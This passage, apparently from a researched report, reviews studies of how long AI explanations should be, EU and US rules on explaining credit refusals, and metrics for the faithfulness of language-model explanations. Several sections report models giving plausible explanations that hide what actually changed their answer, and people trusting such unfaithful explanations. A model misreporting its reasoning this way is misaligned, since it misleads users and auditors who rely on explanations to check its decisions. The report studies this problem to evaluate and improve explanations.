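| Feature importance | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The chatbot may have made people more willing to answer "cannot tell" in general, but this can't explain the whole result, because people using the full Navigator also did better on questions that the explanation could answer. For feature importance, accuracy on these questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4%.

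No group in this larger study used an ordinary chatbot that skipped step 3, so the evidence that correcting the user matters comes mainly from the nine interviews. The test covered the same kinds of inference as the interviews, which the researchers had used to write the Navigator's descriptions. The Navigator may do less well with misunderstandings that nobody anticipated.

### Users who do not know what to ask

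The Navigator can correct a misunderstanding only if the user's question reveals it. Participants in the study had to ask at least five questions about each of two applicants, and they asked about 12 in total. Most people outside a study would probably ask fewer. In Berman and Howes' experiment, only 13 of the 35 conversations included an explanation of the model's predictions, although one person in each pair had been told to find out what the results were based on.

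Even a curious user can't ask about something they don't know exists. The refusal notice in the earlier example listed overdue debts and recent credit inquiries but omitted the applicant's heavy credit use. The applicant could ask many questions about the debts, and get a faithful answer to each, without learning that credit use mattered.

One simple remedy is to offer the next reason when the user replies "ok," as some of the operators did. The user then doesn't have to think of a question. Each message can stay short, and the user can end the conversation at any point. But "ok" can also mean the user has heard enough, so the most useful reasons should come early.

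A system has more reason to volunteer information when the user seems to have a false belief. The user may state the belief in a question, as when someone asks why they are neurotic, or imply it, as when someone uses a response curve to judge a feature's importance. Xuan and colleagues recommend correcting only the misunderstanding at hand. Listing every limitation of an explanation at the start would leave users to work out which ones mattered.

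A system may also need to add definitions of unfamiliar terms. Without being asked, the operators in Berman and Howes' study explained only what the personality traits meant. Paris's system similarly defines any concept that its user model marks as unknown. But definitions can create new misunderstandings. If a system explains that open people are imaginative, the user may think that the model has assessed their imagination, when its only input was their taste in music.

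A system should also mention an omitted fact if it could change what the user does next. The refused applicant who scored 3 could have got the loan either without the default or with more time in their job. A reply that mentions only the default is true and short, but it leaves out the option the applicant can act on, staying in the job and applying again later. With a simple model like this one, the system can check before answering which changes to a single factor would reverse the decision. If there are too many to list, it can at least tell the applicant how many there are and start with those they can check or change.

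Berman and Howes argue that a system should not volunteer reasons that don't come from the model, since even a sensible reason can give the user a false idea of how the model works. A mistaken user who asks no questions is harder to help, because nothing reveals the mistake. Quizzing the user, as in Walton's examination, would reveal it, but few people want that after every answer. A quiz makes more sense when a misunderstanding could do serious harm, such as when a doctor is about to act on a program's advice.

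## Do people understand decisions better from short explanations?

An explanation can make people feel well informed without helping them predict what the system will do. Experiments on explanations therefore need to keep four outcomes apart:

- understanding: can people correctly describe the system or predict its output?
- joint accuracy: how often does a person who uses the system decide correctly?
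- confidence: how sure are people that the system is right, or that they understand it?
- overreliance: how often do people follow the system when it is wrong?

The same explanation can make people more confident and their decisions worse. For example, a loan officer who reads one convincing sentence may feel confident and still approve the wrong applicants.

### When an explanation is too short

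Systems that highlight evidence in a text often look for as few words as possible, because their designers assume that people find short evidence easier to follow. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested this assumption with film reviews. They trained models to classify a review as positive or negative from a fixed share of its words, between 10% and 50%. They then showed only those words to 110 online workers, who guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. For comparison, they also showed the workers random excerpts of the same length.

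When people saw only the 10% of words that the models selected, they guessed correctly 61% of the time, slightly less often than with random words (63%). The models' selections became more useful as they got longer, though the improvement began to level off at about 40% of the text. Earlier studies of the same reviews had mostly used 10% to 30%.

The selected words were enough for the model to make its decision, but not for a reader, who needs context. In one of the paper's examples, a system selects "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

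However, the study used only reviews that the model had classified correctly. Someone who understood the review would therefore give the same answer as someone who understood the model, so the results don't show whether participants understood the model or only the review.

Kulesza and colleagues tested how well people understood the system itself, varying the soundness (truth) and completeness (coverage) of its explanations. Their 17 participants, none with a computer science background, listened to songs from a music recommender and read explanations on paper. The recommender found 15 listeners with similar tastes, then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees, while the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations showed all 15 listeners and an overview of the process,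 while the least complete showed only five listeners and no overview.

The researchers scored each person's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements they made about the system from the number of correct ones. Three of the four best scores came from people whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. Most people whose explanations had a medium level of both scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected this to be the best compromise. Explanations that were sound but incomplete also worked badly.

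People who received the oversimplified but complete explanations had the second-best average score and thought the explanations were well worth the effort. But this group also had the three lowest trust scores. One participant couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanations.

Kulesza and colleagues suggest that if users find a full explanation too much work, designers should reduce soundness before completeness. This may be reasonable for a music player, but a bank that followed the advice would give applicants false reasons. The evidence is also thin, with only four or five people in each group. The score counted correct statements, which may have favored people who had seen more information because they had more to repeat.

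### When extra words only add confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a language model's answer was correct. The questions came from exams and trivia quizzes, and most participants didn't have the expertise to answer the exam questions themselves.

To test the effect of length, the researchers showed 179 of the participants three kinds of answer. The shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." The other two added reasons. Depending on the model, the medium one was typically 24 to 34 words long and the longest 64 to 115. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right.

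Longer explanations did not make people better at spotting wrong answers. The measure was the chance that a person would rate a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 50%. People reached 57% with the shortest answers and 54% with the longest, a difference small enough to be chance. The models' internal confidence scores reached about 75% to 78% on the same measure, so the scores contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

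The explanations didn't improve joint accuracy either. On the exam questions, people who saw explanations from GPT-3.5 chose the right answer 51% of the time, while the model alone was right 52%. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When people overruled a model, they were right less often than it was.

A few words about uncertainty were more useful. People were much less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure." When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's ratings distinguished right from wrong answers better. People's own answers to the exam questions still didn't improve, probably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

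Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in this study. But someone who can't check an answer still has to judge it by how it is written, and a long explanation can look like evidence of careful work.

### Reasoning, summaries and arguments on both sides

Some developers show users a language model's full chain of thought, while others show only a summary. A model can also write an explanation afterward to justify its answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these forms in an experiment with five groups of 25 people.

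The participants were high school graduates who judged answers to difficult math, physics and chemistry problems. They knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgments |
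|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. The full chain of thought led people to accept more right answers but not more wrong ones. The group with no explanation had the highest rate of "false trust", the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong (47.3%).

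People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, so that format looks most promising. But each figure for wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance. The difference between the full chain of thought and its summary, which is the closest this experiment comes to a test of length, could also easily be due to chance.

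After each problem, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The one-sided argument did best, with 83% of responses calling it helpful, and the full chain of thought did worst, at 56.5%. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had answered, so they could not have been a record of how R1 reached its answer.

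People also judged answers less accurately when they found the explanation helpful. When they called a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Palod and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean bad explanations help. Most of the answers in the unhelpful cases happened to be wrong, so people could do better just by distrusting answers in general.

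### Asking questions instead of reading a full report

A conversation might let each person find the right length of explanation, but earlier evaluations of conversational systems, including TalkToModel, had mostly measured whether people liked them. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues tested whether people could predict what a model would do.

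The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants first guessed the model's answers for ten people without help. They then studied ten more cases with explanations, and finally guessed the model's answers for the original ten again. One group received all the explanations at once in a report. The other group saw the same kinds of explanation in a chat window, but only after clicking on a question.

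The group that asked questions predicted the model's decisions significantly better in the final test (p = 0.004), but they did not feel that they understood the model better and were no more confident in their predictions. The people who did best often asked what would happen if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. But both they and the people who did worst rated this kind of explanation the least useful.

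These results come from 107 of the 200 people recruited. The researchers excluded, among others, anyone who justified a final answer by citing "work-life balance," a meaningless fact they had added to catch inattentive participants. Some of the people excluded for this may have been paying attention but misunderstood the model, so the results may apply less well to users who are easily confused.

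Free-form questions can help too. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) reports an experiment in which 60 people tried to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers for the images shown, and differed only in which parts of each image their explanations highlighted. Participants then chatted with a human expert, whom they believed to be an AI system, and repeated the test. With LIME, a method that marks important regions, correct choices rose from 38% to 53%. With Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map, they rose from 82% to 92%. Participants' reported understanding and trust also rose. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or more time to think.

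A later experiment added that comparison. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot called EMCEE to take the expert's role. They assigned 20 people to talk to EMCEE, 20 to talk to LLaVA-1.5, the general model EMCEE was based on, and 20 to reread the explanations for 15 minutes. Participants rated their understanding and trust from 1 to 7. The table averages the results over four explanation methods.

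| Group | Correct choices, before → after | Felt understanding, before → after | Trust, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.2 → 4.1 | 4.1 → 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.9 → 4.7 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.9 → 5.2 | 4.1 → 5.0 |

So more time with the same explanation barely helped, while answers to people's own questions did. However, three raters checked a sample of the answers and judged only about 83% of EMCEE's and 72% of LLaVA's to be factually correct. People trusted the explanations more after conversations with either chatbot.

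### Why a better conversation can lead to worse decisions

The results were much less encouraging when people made decisions with an AI system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice, while the others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chat systems. The first chat system offered fixed questions, the second also reminded people of the facts they had first relied on, and the third used GPT-4 to answer questions people asked in their own words.

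The last two columns cover only cases where the person and the model disagreed at first.

| Explanations | Correct final decisions | Switched when the model was right | Kept their answer when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chat with fixed questions | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chat with reminders | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

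Explanations made people more willing to accept good advice, but also much more willing to give up a correct answer for a wrong one. The two effects largely canceled out, and joint accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. Every group was less accurate than the model alone. With GPT-4, people who were right at first kept their answer only 11% of the time when the model disagreed. The GPT-4 group also spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 22 for people without explanations, so haste doesn't explain the result.

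He et al. suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of understanding. They report in their abstract that people understood better with the chat systems than with the dashboard, but the improvement was not statistically significant. On the one objective measure, the GPT-4 group did worse than all the other groups that received explanations.

This result may not contradict the studies in which conversation helped, because the tasks were different. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict a model's output, whether or not it was correct. In the study by He and colleagues, people had to judge applicants, which requires knowing when the model is wrong. A person can learn that a model gives great weight to credit history without learning which applicants it misjudges.

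The measures of understanding also differed. He and colleagues asked participants which three facts had most influenced their *own* decision, and compared these with an estimate of which facts had most influenced the model. Someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. The poor result for the GPT-4 group may partly reflect how people made their own decisions rather than how well they understood the model.

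The studies also differed in what they compared conversation with. Mindlin and colleagues used a report that showed everything at once, while He and colleagues used a dashboard that let people open one explanation at a time. Perhaps people learn more when they choose what to look at, and it matters little whether they do so in a chat window. Differences between users are a less likely explanation, since nearly all the participants were laypeople, although Zhang and colleagues recruited mainly at a university.

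### What designers can conclude about length

These experiments don't support a general rule that shorter is better, or a particular ideal length. Shen and colleagues' 40% applies to film reviews, and we shouldn't expect it to hold for loan files. Explanations seem to help when they contain the information that the person's task requires. A few extracted words may be too little to convey a review, while nine words can be enough to warn someone that an answer is doubtful.

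There is also some evidence for letting people open the details in steps. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026) describes a test of this with 32 people, who read about the data behind a property recommendation tool and then wrote critiques of it. Some saw a summary and others a detailed account, either all at once or in stages. Detailed explanations in stages led to the best critiques, and people found them about as easy to process as the summaries. The same details shown all at once did not consistently lead to better critiques than a summary. The evidence is weak, with about eight people per version and no published effect sizes, but it is consistent with Mindlin and colleagues' larger study.

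People in the property study preferred the summaries because they found them comfortable to read. Designers who choose a length by asking users what they like may therefore end up with explanations that are pleasant but less useful. It is safer to ask people to predict the system's decisions in new cases, including some where the system is wrong, because overreliance can't be detected if the system is always right.

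### What the experiments leave open about faithfulness

Only Kulesza and colleagues deliberately varied how truthfully an explanation described the system, and their study had 17 participants. The participants were poor at identifying an explanation's flaws. Those given the oversimplified but complete version rated it as slightly more sound than complete, when the opposite was true.

Most of the other studies used explanations that may not have been faithful. Steyvers and colleagues asked models to write reasons for answers they had already chosen, and did not check whether those reasons had produced the answers. Mindlin and colleagues and He and colleagues relied partly on methods that only approximate what a model does. Zhang and colleagues selected images for which the more accurate classifiers had more sensible explanations. They did this so that people who understood the explanations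 could pick the right classifier, but the test also rewarded people for trusting whatever looked sensible. Outside the experiment, the more accurate model does not always have the more sensible explanation.

To isolate the effect of faithfulness, researchers would need a system whose reasons they know, such as the lender that adds up three facts. They could write a true and a false explanation of the same decision, equally long and plausible, show each to a different group, and see which group better predicts the lender's next decisions. They could then shorten both explanations and repeat the test. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a short explanation helped because it described the decision well or because it matched what people already believed.

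Asking people whether they trust an explanation doesn't show whether short explanations help them understand decisions better. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people rated language model responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with genuine ones when they saw only one kind. Users normally see only one explanation, so a company that replaced a true reason with a smoother false one might see no change in its satisfaction surveys.

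## What does the law require a short explanation to contain?

Users often can't tell a true reason from a smoother false one, so they need other protection, and in lending the law provides some of it. EU and US law both require companies to explain certain refusals briefly and truthfully, but they differ on what a brief explanation must include.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The main European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her as a poor credit risk.

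Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person seriously affected by a decision that a machine makes alone can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved." Austria's data protection authority ordered D&B to give CK this information. D&B had already told her that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" in her score, and it argued that a trade secret protected it from having to say more. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this explanation was not enough. D&B disclosed nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had met its obligation.

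CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges saw clear signs that D&B's information was wrong. It described her credit as very good, yet the actual assessment had led to the refusal. If the information was wrong, D&B's short explanation did not faithfully describe how she had been assessed.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought D&B should give CK the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges of data it assigned the same value. The expert thought D&B should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

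### Neither a formula nor every step

The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data D&B used. A company can't avoid this duty by pointing out that its system is complicated.

A company also can't comply just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The court reasoned that people need to understand the reasons for a fully automated decision to effectively use their GDPR rights to give their view of it and contest it. The court rejected only the "mere communication" of a formula, so a company could presumably attach one to a readable explanation.

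For credit profiles like CK's, the court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data. This is close to the contrastive explanations used in formal work. It can be short, and it doesn't require the company to publish its formula. But the court did not specify which of the possibly many changes a company has to mention.

The requirement to describe what D&B "actually" did mattered in CK's case. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the result D&B had given her, D&B would have to explain why they differed and how it had reached the real assessment. CK could also demand to see the real profile.

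However, the ruling does not require an explanation detailed enough for CK to check whether it is faithful. She can check her personal data under a separate right of access, but correct data don't show how the system used them. In practice, a regulator or a court would have to investigate.

The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant can see. The Vienna court had proposed that the authority or court also use the secret material to check the company's explanation, but the Court of Justice mentioned only the weighing of interests.

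### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right in CK's case covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions an organization bases on a high-risk AI system's output even if an employee has the final say. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

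It is less clear when lenders have to comply. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that this date has not changed. But COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission had proposed a delay until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems such as credit scoring, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that lawmakers replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates.

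A lender could argue that Article 86 can't apply until the postponed rules for high-risk systems do, because the right covers only those systems. An applicant could reply that Article 86 is a separate right and that the general date still holds. For now, someone refused by a machine alone can more safely rely on the GDPR.

### Refusals of credit in the United States

The US rules are much older and apply whether or not a lender uses AI. They come from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, summarizes the rules in a manual for its examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026). A lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give the specific principal reasons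 in writing or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for those reasons.

The official comments on the regulation, in CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, add several rules about the reasons:

- They must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored."
- The lender can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant may not see why it matters, as with "age of automobile."
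- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence."

The comments cite no evidence for the figure of four, and the experiments on explanation length don't suggest an ideal number. The figure is also only advice. If a model refused someone for six equally important reasons, a lender that listed only four would break the rule against leaving out a principal reason.

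A lender can't shorten its notice to "you did not reach the qualifying score" either. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), a consumer group, points out in a letter to members of Congress that such general statements are legally insufficient.

### Which US guidance still stands?

The CFPB once issued more detailed guidance on AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders not to use complex algorithms if that kept them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It warned that after-the-fact explanations of a model only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check the approximation. A second circular, 2023-03, warned lenders against relying on the checklist in the regulation's sample forms. A reason such as "purchasing history" could be too vague, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons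 for credit denials* (2023) explains.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it cited a general policy of issuing guidance only when doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, and said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final." The National Consumer Law Center argues that the circulars' reasoning is still valuable because the CFPB did not withdraw them on their merits.

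In a conflicting report, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) wrote that the CFPB restated the duty in a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. This may be a mistake, since the description closely matches Circular 2022-03, from May 2022. Five weeks after Liput's column, the National Consumer Law Center was still quoting the two withdrawn circulars as the CFPB's statements on the subject. A lender shouldn't rely on the reported circular without finding its original text.

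The underlying duty doesn't depend on any of these circulars. The CFPB's July 2026 manual still includes the rules on refusal notices. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect that month, and none concerns the notices. The most important removed a test for policies with discriminatory effects.

But enforcement is probably weaker, because the CFPB announced in the 2025 notice that it was reducing its own enforcement to what statutes require. Applicants can still sue for their actual losses and, according to the manual, up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case.

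Some states are adding duties. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This should help applicants find errors in data that a short list of reasons leaves out. Applicants will still need the reasons, because a complete list of data doesn't show which entries mattered.

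### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a lender uses an AI system that has learned from past loans to score applicants. Everyone starts with 130 points and needs at least 100. The system makes these deductions:

- 15 points for a missed payment in the past year
- 10 points for a credit card balance above half the limit
- 10 points for less than a year in the current job
- a further 25 points for having both a high balance and a new job

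An applicant with all three problems scores 70, and the system refuses the loan automatically. Under Regulation B, the lender could write:

> We have refused your application for a loan. Our principal reasons were:
>
> 1. Missed payment in the past year
> 2. Credit card balance compared with limit
> 3. Length of employment

The lender would also have to give its name and address and identify the federal agency that enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the card balance came from a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would require the lender to disclose that source.

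Under the GDPR, as the Court of Justice interprets it, an applicant who asked for an explanation might receive this:

> A computer program refused your application. It starts every applicant with the same number of points and deducts some for signs of risk. You lost points for a missed payment in the past year, a card balance above half your limit, and less than a year in your job. The largest deduction was for having a high balance and a new job at the same time. You would have got the loan with a lower balance or a year in your job, but we would still have refused it if the only difference had been that you hadn't missed the payment.

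Article 86 puts more weight on the part the AI system played:

> Our AI system scored your application and refused it automatically. No employee reviewed the decision. The main elements were your high card balance and the short time you have been in your job, which together brought your score below our minimum.

These are only possible wordings. The GDPR version is the longest, but it's the only one that shows what would have changed the result. The lender could give this explanation even if it considered the size of its deductions a trade secret, because the text contains no point values.

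### When every reason is true

Each item in the US notice is accurate, because all three factors lowered the applicant's score. But the missed payment did not change the outcome. Without it, the applicant would have scored 85, which is still too low. Either a lower balance or a longer time in the job would have raised the score to 105, enough for approval. An applicant who saw the missed payment listed first might wait a year for it to stop counting, reapply with the same high balance and another new job, and be refused again.

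The official comments don't prevent this. They allow two methods for choosing which reasons to give. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants.

In this example, the applicants who only just passed scored 105. They all had a missed payment, plus either a high balance or a new job. We assume that half had a high balance and half had a new job, and that among all applicants, 10% have a missed payment, 30% a high balance and 30% a new job. The table leaves out the 25 joint points because they don't belong to any single factor.

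| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | −15 | −15 | 0 | −1.5 | 13.5 |
| High card balance | −10 | −5 | 5 | −3 | 7 |
| New job | −10 | −5 | 5 | −3 | 7 |

The first method selects the balance and the job, the two factors that determined the outcome. The second lists the missed payment first, although it did not affect the outcome. Regulation B accepts both methods, so two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different reasons.

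The result also depends on how the lender allocates the joint points. If it split them evenly between the balance and the job, both methods would rank those two factors first. The comments address each factor separately and contain no instructions for points that arise only from a combination.

Even a notice that listed only the balance and the job could mislead the applicant. They might think both had to change, and so wait until they had been in the job for a year before reapplying, even though paying down the card would have been enough.

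A European explanation could also mislead by mentioning only the job, since paying down the card may be quicker.

In this case, a lender could avoid both misunderstandings by listing only the balance and the job, then adding, "Changing either one would have been enough." Regulation B allows this sentence but doesn't require it.

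## What does an explanation in words lose when it is shortened?

A lender with a points system can check whether its notice names the factors that led to the denial. An explanation that a language model writes in its own words is harder to check because there are no points to compare it with. Shortening it could make it less faithful by cutting the real reason, or more faithful by cutting irrelevant details.

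In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) studied 75 language models and found that some faithfulness scores favor short explanations even when longer ones reveal more about what influenced the model.

### Inserting a word into the question

Their test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the question and ask again in a fresh conversation.
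3. Check whether the answer has changed. If it has, the word influenced the model.
4. Check whether the model's new explanation mentions the word.

In one question, a teacher warns her students about their behavior in a museum, and the model Qwen 2.5 72B had to decide whether this supports or contradicts the statement that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. It answered that the text does neither. When the researchers inserted "exultantly" before "enjoy," the model changed its answer to "contradiction," and its explanation mentioned the new word.

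In another question, an older man sweeps the ground while someone enters a building. The model was 99.8% confident that the text doesn't show whether the man is outdoors. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building," it became 94% confident that he was. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. This sensible-sounding explanation doesn't account for the change, because the man was sweeping the ground in both versions, and it never mentions the added word "greyish."

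### Why repeating the question got a perfect score

An older version of this test comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023). It uses only the inserted words that changed the answer and measures how many of them the explanations mention.

A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole question as its explanation, because the repeated text never leaves out an influential inserted word. But it also includes all the words that had no influence, so the reader can't tell which ones mattered. Siegel and colleagues proved that even a model that answers at random can get a perfect score this way.

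They fixed this by treating each explanation as a prediction. If it mentions the inserted word, it predicts that the word mattered. Two rates then describe a model's explanations:

- hit rate (H): the share of influential words that the explanations mention
- false-alarm rate (A): the share of harmless words that the explanations mention

The older test measures only the hit rate. Repeating the question gives a 100% hit rate but also a 100% false-alarm rate. Asking for completeness can have a similar effect. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found that models told to report every hint in a question did so, but also reported hints in 68% of cases that had none.

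Siegel and colleagues combine the two rates in a correlation called phi:

phi = √k × (H − A) / √[(kH + A) × (k(1 − H) + 1 − A)]

Here k is the number of influential words divided by the number of harmless ones. Phi is 1 if the explanations mention every influential word and no harmless ones, and about 0 if mentioning a word has nothing to do with its influence. It closely matches a more complicated correlation from *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024), which also accounts for how much each word shifts the model's confidence. Researchers can calculate phi from the model's text alone, so they can use it on commercial models that don't output their confidence in each answer.

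### How a score can favor short explanations

Suppose researchers insert 1,000 words and only 14 of them change the model's answer. The model generates explanations in two styles, concise and comprehensive. These numbers are invented.

| | Concise | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned (of 14) | 30% (about 4) | 80% (about 11) |
| Harmless words mentioned (of 986) | 5% (about 49) | 50% (493) |
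| Gap between the two rates | 25 points | 30 points |
| Score on the older test | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Phi | 0.13 | 0.07 |

The comprehensive style separates influential words from harmless ones better when measured by the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but its phi is only about half as high. There are 70 harmless words for every influential one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

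Phi does reflect a useful difference between the two styles. About 8% of the words mentioned in the concise explanations mattered, compared with 2% in the comprehensive ones, so a reader can rely a little more on what a concise explanation mentions. But the concise explanations miss about ten of the 14 influential words, while the comprehensive ones miss about three. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever uses ethnicity would probably prefer the longer explanations, despite the false alarms.

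The ranking also depends on which words the researchers insert. If 70% of the insertions mattered and the two rates stayed the same, phi would be 0.27 for the concise style and 0.30 for the comprehensive one. Comparing styles by phi alone can therefore favor short explanations because most of the inserted words did not matter.

To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues propose a second measure, F-AUROC. They ask the model for explanations of several lengths and plot each length with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. They add a point at 0% on both axes for an empty explanation and a point at 100% on both for one that repeats everything. They then join the outermost points and measure the area under the line. An area of 0.5 means the explanations contain no information about which words mattered, and an area of 1 is a perfect score.

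In the example, the area would be 0.625 with the concise style alone and 0.65 with the comprehensive style alone. With both styles it is 0.705, because the measure is higher for a model that can produce explanations at different levels of detail. The share of influential words doesn't affect the result.

### The effects of length instructions and model size

Siegel and colleagues inserted 20,000 words into each of three sets of questions. They asked the instruction-following models for explanations that were "very concise," "concise," "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive," or gave them no instruction about length.

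Concise explanations from Qwen 2.5 72B appeared more faithful than comprehensive ones by both phi and the older correlation. The difference was largest for questions about which of two sentences violates common sense. Only 1.4% of insertions changed the model's answer to these questions, the same proportion as in the invented example.

Asking for more detail, however, generally raised both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and asking for less lowered both. Models that imitated human-written examples wrote explanations of about the same length, and both rates were higher where the human explanations were longer. Shortening therefore seems to remove some of the real reasons, the words that influenced the decision, along with the irrelevant details.

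Larger models did better on this trade-off. F-AUROC rose with size within each model family, and larger Qwen 2.5 models could mention more influential words without mentioning more harmless ones. The models with published sizes ranged from about half a billion to more than 70 billion parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

A different test also favors larger models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer, then gave them the edited text to see whether the answer changed. The success rate was about 12 percentage points higher with each doubling in model size. When the researchers told models to identify the key words first, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence people had marked, but they succeeded less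 often. The smaller edits looked more sensible to a human reader but gave a less accurate picture of what the model relied on.

Brevity can raise scores for other properties too. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) measured how well source documents supported a model's answers, which the paper also calls faithfulness. Concise answers scored higher than verbose ones at first, because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. After a statistical adjustment for length, verbose answers scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.71. The test covered only 50 answers in each style, but it shows why a comparison of styles should report length alongside the score.

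### What happens when developers train for the score

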